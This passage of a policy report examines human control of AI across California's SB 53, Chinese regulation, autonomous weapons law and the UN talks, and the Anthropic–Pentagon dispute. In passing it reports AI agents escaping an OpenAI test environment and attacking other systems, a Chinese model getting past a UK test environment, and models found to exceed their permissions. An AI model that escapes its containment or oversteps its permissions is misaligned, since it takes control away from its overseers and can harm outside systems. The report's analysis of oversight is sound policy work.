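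### Are they premature?

Others think lawmakers know too little to write stricter rules. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

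Ziosi and colleagues recognize that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They propose using laws like SB 53 to produce evidence for later laws. They accept that further legislation should follow SB 53, and that California needs better information about serious incidents.

The incident weakened the argument that the risk is hypothetical. It also somewhat weakened the argument for gathering evidence first, at least as SB 53 now does it, because a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report of one of the clearest warnings so far. The objection to detailed technical rules is still reasonable. If the UN panel's more serious explanation is correct, nobody yet knows which safeguards will hold against more capable agents, and a statute that prescribed today's methods could give the false security that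 Newsom feared. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about prescribing safeguards, but it has little force against requiring developers to report when safeguards fail.

### Who inside the company can stop the work?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think this debate pays too much attention to machines. Anthropic's published rules forbid its models from ever resisting shutdown, and Microsoft has drafted a similar rule. Such rules do not settle who may order a shutdown, or who is responsible for failing to order one.

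They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. Every company should be able to name a person who can halt the training or release of a model, or stop an agent that is already running. Someone who can only recommend a pause or publish concerns doesn't count. The company should also say whether anyone has ever used or tested this power, because until someone has, there is only the company's word that it exists.

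They propose three measures:

- a named person responsible for every consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it beforehand
- an outside supervisor with the authority to stop the work
- published figures comparing the time it takes to build a system with the time it takes to check it.

A company could start by publishing its internal arrangements without waiting for its competitors or a new law. The outside supervisor would come later, first by contract and then by statute. Starting with publication makes the proposal practical, but it would not by itself stop a company from appointing a challenger who never objects. Under the proposal, challengers would have protection from retaliation, and their pay and promotion would not depend on the decision going ahead.

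Companies can choose to pause training, but doing so is harder when competitors continue. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In early September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

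Whether someone with the power to call a halt would have prevented the OpenAI incident depends on what went wrong in May. If the engineers really did not understand what they were seeing, that power would not have helped, and the company needed better monitoring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, suspects that OpenAI saw warning signs and carried on as usual. If he is right, this was the failure Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. The August investigation can't settle the matter because the investigators had agreed not to examine it.

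## What does China mean by "controllable" AI?

Chinese officials use "controllable" for at least three things: technology that foreign governments can't cut off, content that the state can supervise, and machines that people can direct and stop. Official texts have called for human control of machines for years, but most aren't legally binding. The binding rules for companies that launch chatbots mainly concern what content the chatbots may produce. In November 2026 the government promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, and the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival.

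### One phrase, several meanings

The usual Chinese phrase is *anquan kekong*, which translates as "secure and controllable" or "safe and controllable". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that *anquan* can mean safety or security. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may therefore be about runaway systems, hacking or politically sensitive content, and is often about all three.

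"Controllable" is also unclear. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

China's preference for domestic technology is older than the current AI boom. In 2014 its banking regulator told banks that about 75% of their information technology should be "secure and controllable" by 2019, which foreign suppliers took as an attempt to replace them. In a 2016 strategy, the government complained that certain core technologies were "under others' control", according to the Center for Strategic Translation. In April 2025, with the United States restricting chip exports, President Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of AI hardware and software, according to the timeline in MERICS' *Artificial Intelligence*. In this sense,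 technology is controllable if it does not depend on foreign suppliers, even if nobody can stop the AI agent running on it.

Officials often combine the meanings. Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* describes a speech in which Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, called for self-reliance that could withstand foreign pressure and for AI that remains safe and controllable. The phrase alone is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese text is about human control of machines. A mention of people stopping a system, or the separate term *shikong* ("loss of control"), is better evidence.

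### From the right to suspend a system to circuit breakers

In 2019 a government-appointed expert group published principles for "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" AI, as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The group's ethical norms of September 2021, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, were more specific. They call for AI to always remain under human control, and for people to be able to choose whether to accept an AI service and to stop interacting with it or suspend the system's operation at any time.

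The power to suspend resembles the stop function in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. But the norms give this power to people in general, without specifying who must build the switch or who may use it. A passenger can close a chatbot, for example, but shouldn't be able to suspend a city's traffic control system. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute points out that the norms also don't specify how anyone would enforce them.

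Three years later, in September 2024, the AI Safety Governance Framework added loss of control to China's official list of AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, guided the writing of the framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

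Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, warned that humans could lose control of an AI system after a sudden leap in its intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

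These suggestions are closer to engineering than the 2021 norms were, but they depend, as kill switches usually do, on someone choosing the trigger in advance or recognising the problem in time.

The framework is non-binding guidance, but it has more practical weight than the ethical norms because it feeds into technical standards. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, the standards committee TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades these risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

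Chinese national standards can be compulsory or recommended. A standard on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, is compulsory, but no compulsory standard deals specifically with loss of control.

The May 2026 policy document on AI agents takes a similar approach and reserves final decisions for users. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that it lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks. It is also mainly a guide for regulators and industry.

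### What a company must do to launch a chatbot

The central text for public chatbots in China is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures are binding and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They would cover a Hangzhou company that trained its own language model and offered it to the public as a chatbot, but not if the company used the model only for its own research or office work.

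When preparing the model, the company must use lawful training data and try to prevent discrimination. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms national unity or spreads false information. The measures treat the company as the producer of the chatbot's output and therefore hold it responsible for the content.

The measures require a **security assessment** if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators have read this broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. TC260 published criteria for the assessment in February 2024, and a recommended national standard has since replaced them. The 2024 criteria listed 31 risks, the first group of which concerned violations of core socialist values. The company had to test the chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers had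 to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise pass. But these tests measure a chatbot's answers, and although the 2024 document advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, it set no test or pass mark for this.

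**Filing with the regulator.** The company submits its assessment, its test questions and information about its training data to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the chatbot before the central office makes a decision. This "filing", as officials call it, works much like a licence in practice because the company can't safely launch until it is complete. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's filed model usually goes through a simpler registration procedure. Separate rules from 2022 also require the company to file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch.

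If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company running it must stop generating and spreading the content, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also handle complaints and act against users who break the law. If it refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable power to stop a company's work.

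China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't require companies to build an override. Other provisions require companies to secure their networks and prepare for incidents, and the amendment raised the fines for serious breaches.

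China's new rules on AI ethics review ask organisations doing AI research and development to ensure "controllable and trustworthy artificial intelligence", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The earlier draft covered work that might threaten health, human dignity, the environment or public order, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. It built on several texts, including general rules for science ethics from 2023, as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) shows.

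Under those 2023 rules, an ethics committee reviews a project, and outside experts must check the committee's result for the most sensitive kinds of project. These include highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger safety or health, and systems that can mobilise public opinion. The Hangzhou chatbot would more likely fall into the second category than the first. The outside check is not required if another approval process already covers ethics.

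| Step | Content | Human control of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 measures | Detailed duties | Little, apart from stopping illegal output |
| Security assessment | Test questions with pass marks | A general warning in the 2024 criteria, with no test |
| Filing | Regulator can test the answers | Regulator can delay or prevent a public launch |
| Cybersecurity Law | Duties to deal with illegal information | Network security duties, and a general commitment by the state on AI |
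| Ethics review | Covers systems that can mobilise opinion | Covers some highly autonomous systems, and asks for controllable AI |

If the chatbot also made decisions about people, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law would let them refuse a solely automated one.

Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The steps for bringing a chatbot to market support this view, because a company could pass almost all of them by showing that its model refuses the questions it is supposed to refuse, without showing that the model would stop when told to.

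### What the rules miss

The largest gap is that the 2023 measures don't cover models that a company is still testing internally, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. If the same thing happened at a Chinese laboratory and the agents attacked another Chinese company, the victim might have to report the attack within hours under cybersecurity incident rules. It is much less clear that the laboratory would have to report what its agents had done.

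This is a practical problem, because Chinese models can do such things too. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A question-based filing test would not reveal this ability.

Some Chinese specialists acknowledge the gap. Hu Naying (2026), in *A Warning from AI Overstepping Its Bounds*, argues that risk is moving from harmful content to unauthorised action. Hu helps run safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, a state research body. CAICT repeated some of the reported tests and found that certain frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under particular conditions. Hu cautions that such incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control. But Hu thinks China still needs to improve its methods for evaluating models in development, dangerous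 autonomous abilities and behaviour after release.

Hu's remedies are close to those that Singapore recommends for agents. Hu recommends isolating the network instead of relying on telling a model not to use the internet, and having a person confirm actions that involve money, important data or production equipment. Operators should also be able to halt a task and withdraw an agent's permissions. A binding standard that required all this would strengthen human control more than any of the steps the Hangzhou company now faces.

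The filing system gives China an advantage here. Companies already expect the regulator to test their products before release, so the CAC could add tests of dangerous abilities without creating a new procedure. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Such tests would come too late to prevent an accident during development unless they also covered internal models.

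### The promised AI law

China has no comprehensive AI statute. According to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that the government would speed up work on one. He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for a system's whole life cycle.

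Standards for the whole life cycle could close the gap before launch if they were compulsory and covered training and internal tests. Wang gave no date and described no duty to build in human control. The timetable is also uncertain, because the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and none followed. The planning agency had already promised in July 2026 to accelerate the law, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site.

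### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (2026) long essay *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

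According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also disputable, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

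Xi had already spoken of loss of control at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, which Arcesati believes was his first known reference to the risk for AI specifically. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The 2021 norms already included this idea, so the change was mainly that Xi himself was now expressing it.

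### Is the concern real?

Much of China's work on loss of control has a domestic audience, which suggests that the concern is sincere. The CAC launched Framework 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later and would have suited diplomacy better. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. CAICT's repeated testing also suggests sincerity, because a government that cared only about appearances would have little need to repeat the tests.

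MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites official statements as grounds for hope. MIRI is an American institute that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger. The statements are weaker evidence than the tests, because officials can easily call for human control without accepting any limit on Chinese companies.

Other observers give more weight to diplomatic motives. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing in the DigiChina collection, says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while their own models lagged. Now that these models are near the frontier, Lu says, China has more to gain from showing foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries, though Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. An expert quoted by China Daily presented Framework 2.0 as a "China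 solution" for the world.

The *Qiushi* essay partly fits this account. It gives one sentence to the warning about survival and a whole paragraph to geopolitics, including export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. Its plan for building trust starts with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, so cooperation on loss of control would presumably come later. In July, *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the journal's website, had used the OpenAI incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. Sina Finance reports that at the November press conference, Wang likewise mentioned that a Chinese model had helped respond to an international security incident, then called for shared rules.

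China's fear of losing control of AI can still be sincere even though, as sceptics point out, these texts serve its interests. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. A government so determined to keep power has reason to worry about this, whatever it thinks of Western arguments about existential risk. It might worry sooner than a government used to sharing power with companies.

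The party may nevertheless want to control something different from what foreign safety researchers have in mind. Arcesati sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about AI systems with misaligned goals. She points to another essay in the party's theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, which seems to favour a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Rules based on that idea could restrict how much people rely on AI, or give officials more authority over companies, without preventing a laboratory from training a model it can't reliably stop.

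China's technical bodies seem to take the concern seriously, but there is less evidence that the leadership puts it ahead of growth. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both practice and rhetoric, and the binding rules still fit that judgement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such work could lead to the intelligence explosion described in the *Qiushi* essay, but the essay did not call for slowing that work down.

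## Does the law require human control over weapons?

No treaty expressly requires people to control autonomous weapons, and AI statutes generally exempt the armed forces. The law of war makes commanders responsible for what they attack, but lawyers disagree on whether that law allows a machine to choose individual targets. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

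### AI statutes leave the armed forces out

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies or uses them. If an army and a police force buy the same face-recognition system, the Act covers the police's use but not the army's. South Korea and Vietnam have similar exemptions, and the White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI does not cover national security systems.

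The AI Act will require a means of stopping software that ranks CVs, but it has no such requirement for armed drones. Its recitals explain that defence is mainly a matter for the member states and that international law is a better framework for lethal force. This would be a good reason if international law set comparable requirements, but it does not.

### What a commander must already do

International humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions:

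- Forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such.
- Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage.
- They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
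- Under Article 36, states must review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.

The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, but customary law binds them to its core rules on protecting civilians. None of the rules mentions autonomy.

Some lawyers think the rules require human control anyway. The duties fall on people, and weighing civilian lives against a military advantage takes judgement that depends on the current state of the battle. Somebody must also still be following events to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack. Others reply that armies have long used weapons that hit their targets without further human input, such as homing missiles and naval mines. In their view, a commander who sends a weapon into a defined area has already made the decision that the law requires.

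Much of this dispute depends on what counts as "an attack". If every strike is a separate attack, a person has to judge each one, but if a two-hour mission is a single attack, one careful judgement beforehand may be enough. The second reading is reasonable for a short mission in a place the commander knows well. It becomes much less convincing as the weapon searches for longer, because the commander's information goes out of date.

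Governments disagree too. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose its form. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, has recommended new binding rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit where, when and against what they use the rest.

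### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have used it ever since. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group argues that governments must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks such control. It points out that much of the difficulty arises because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike it.

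The group also welcomed a sentence in the 2024 UN draft that extended the definition of autonomous weapons to those needing only "nominal human input" after activation. Under that definition, an army could not have avoided the rules by having a soldier tap "approve" at every alert. Data protection authorities similarly refuse to count a clerk who confirms every score as human involvement.

Treaty supporters don't all define "meaningful" human control the same way. Under a strict definition, a person must approve each target. Under a looser one, a person must understand the weapon, limit where and how long it operates and what types of target it can attack, and be able to intervene.

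### The wording in the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would also bar states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

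The term "context-appropriate" allows less supervision of a weapon that shoots down missiles at sea than of one that operates in a town. It also doesn't specify when a person has to act. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The same question arises for AI agents under Article 14 of the AI Act.

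The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair and the Turkish delegation both described its requirement as "control and human judgment". In that phrase, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could perhaps argue that software may exercise the control. Most delegations would probably reject that argument, but the earlier word order did not allow it.

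Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components that work together and can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. An army therefore can't exclude a weapon from the definition by adding a human approver if the weapon can also work without one. South Korea's AI Basic Act takes the opposite approach to civilian systems.

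In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that the new definition of these weapons may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, any sensor whose data might be used in a strike could count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. The chair thought the new wording had not changed the meaning.

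Sari's point also matters for supervision. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the sensor that detects the target may change from day to day, so an officer who has to control "the weapon" may not know in advance which machines it consists of.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has argued that judgment differs from control, because a person can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon without steering it or approving its targets.

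The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces use them. It exempts certain defensive systems from this review, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under human supervision. The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

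These are real safeguards, but they are internal policy. The Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases and rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered an update of the directive that month, but the Pentagon had not released the update by late September (IANS, 2026, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

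### A drone that selects its own targets

Suppose an army sends a drone to spend two hours searching 100 square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The drone attacks any vehicle that matches its target profile, without an operator's approval. An operator can call it off as long as the radio link works.

The drone counts as autonomous under the UN definition because "armoured vehicles in this area" is a category of targets within which the machine makes the choice. The chair distinguished such categories from a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

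Suppose the drone's software recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2% of lorries for them, and that there are ten armoured vehicles in the area. In a desert with five civilian lorries, the drone would on average match nine armoured vehicles and 0.1 lorries, so about 1% of its matches would be civilian. If the area included a busy road with 200 civilian lorries, the drone would on average match four of them, and about 31% of its matches would be civilian. Because the drone is the same in both cases, a rule about the weapon alone can't determine whether its use is lawful.

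| | Empty desert | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Existing humanitarian law | Probably lawful, if the whole mission counts as one attack | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Meaningful human control, strict version | No, because nobody approves each target | No |
| Meaningful human control, looser version | Probably, given the limits and the power to call the drone off | No, because the limits are too wide |
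| UN experts' text of September 2026 | Probably, because it leaves the form of control open | No, because the use would break humanitarian law |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after senior review and testing | No, because commanders must follow the law of war |

The formulas give the same result for the road, where the expected harm to civilians already rules out the attack. They give different results for the desert, where the commander can reasonably expect the mission as a whole to be lawful but nobody judges the individual strike. People who object to the desert mission usually have a moral reason as well as a legal one. They don't think a machine should decide to kill a person, even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully kill.

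If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer stop the drone, and the supervision that the looser version relies on disappears. A rule that made the drone return to base when it lost contact would preserve control. But armies want autonomy partly because jamming defeats remotely piloted drones, so they would resist such a rule. A sensible compromise might let the drone continue only for a few minutes and only where the commander has good reason to think there are no civilians.

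Some governments would not treat this drone as a problem. Turkey reads the UN text as allowing autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has authorised, and as not requiring constant, direct control. China has an even narrower view of which weapons are unacceptable. In a 2022 working paper, it described a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, people cannot stop it once it is running and it kills indiscriminately, so a drone with a working abort command would not count as unacceptable.

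### What the United States and Russia removed

The experts' text was stronger before its last day of negotiation. IANS, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a duty for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that the final version dropped references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators determine how a system chose a target and who was responsible.

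The deleted duty to review targets may be the most serious loss, because it would also have covered software that only proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. IANS cites an earlier *Post* report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though many people may have worked in parallel and spent longer on each. Experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume that officers working quickly would notice the software's mistakes. Commanders must still verify targets as far as feasible, but this general duty is vaguer than an explicit duty to check the AI's proposals.

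According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which covers part of what "predictable" meant. It also includes measures on responsibility. Austria called the result well below its expectations but "no minor feat".

Even the agreed text may require less than it appears to. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects a state's existing obligations, and that the references to control and judgement create no new standard. If other governments take the same view, the text will settle little of the disagreement about what existing law requires.

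### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

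The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is specific. The proposal first called for a "protocol", which would have been binding, and then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

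Governments therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, but they have not decided whether it will be binding or prohibit anything. The United States had wanted even less, proposing a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, *The Science Diplomat* reported in November 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal by the end of 2026.

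The two-year period is an improvement on 13 years of open-ended discussion, but it does not change the incentives. Russia says autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm of war, and it can use the same veto in 2028.

Løvold thinks countries that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Countries have done this before, with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, many of the most advanced systems would be unregulated. But the treaty could discourage suppliers in the countries that joined and give everyone a clearer definition of human control.

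### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

The clearest commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made this commitment together. The statement is political, so neither country would break the law by ignoring it, and it set up no way for either to check the other's compliance.

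The commitment is also narrow, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the screen showed so few missiles. A leader who receives a warning, an assessment and a recommendation from connected AI systems would have fewer independent grounds for doubting them, even if a human still gave the order.

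America's 2022 review of nuclear policy goes further than its statement with China. It promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" covers the warning systems that the statement leaves out. But this too is policy, which a later administration can change.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments described the result differently. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December 2026 that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had already used in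 July.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim. According to *Voice of America*, he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the idea from nuclear weapons to all military decisions, which would be a large step. But "involved" is vague enough to cover both a commander who sends out a drone and a soldier who approves a target after two seconds. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise, and their officials may remember it differently. The US position in Geneva that month is also hard to reconcile with a firm commitment, because a country that had accepted human involvement in every military decision would have less reason to resist a binding rule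 requiring it. American officials could answer that they object to the treaty and its definitions rather than to the principle.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because so little is settled in law, the supplier of a military AI system may try to set its own limits on how the system is used. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select targets with no human involved. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds.

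Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to *The Next Web*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

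The rulings reach opposite results, but they concern separate designations, so both can remain in effect for now. They address the government's power to exclude a supplier, not how much human control a weapon needs.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This exposes an ambiguity in the idea of controllability, because a requirement that "people" can stop a system leaves open which people. A developer that can change or restrict a model after delivery has more control over it, which may help if the model turns out to be dangerous. But for an army during an operation, the same ability means that an outside company could interfere with its equipment.

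A contract has some advantages over the existing rules. It can prohibit a particular use outright, whereas the directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgement, and the supplier can enforce the contract by withholding the product. But it binds only one supplier. If Anthropic refuses to provide a model for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. The restriction may therefore change who builds the system without changing how much control people have over it.

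The government's best argument is that elected officials, rather than a company's managers, should decide how the armed forces fight. This is a strong objection to letting suppliers write military policy, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier, since the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere. The argument also assumes that elected officials have made the decision, when the Pentagon has mostly made it in a directive that it can revise by itself.

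Congress could decide the question by statute, which would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied its AI model. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

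## What have international bodies agreed, and does it bind anyone?

Governments have agreed many times that people should stay in control of AI, but almost none of these agreements creates legal duties. The one treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, has not entered into force and does not expressly require human oversight. The OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the UN General Assembly have adopted texts that are not legally binding. In September 2026, leaders of about 20 countries called for a possible international institution to help verify that frontier models are under control, but the United States and China did not join them.

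### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on AI covers activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It binds states, which must change their own laws or practices where necessary.

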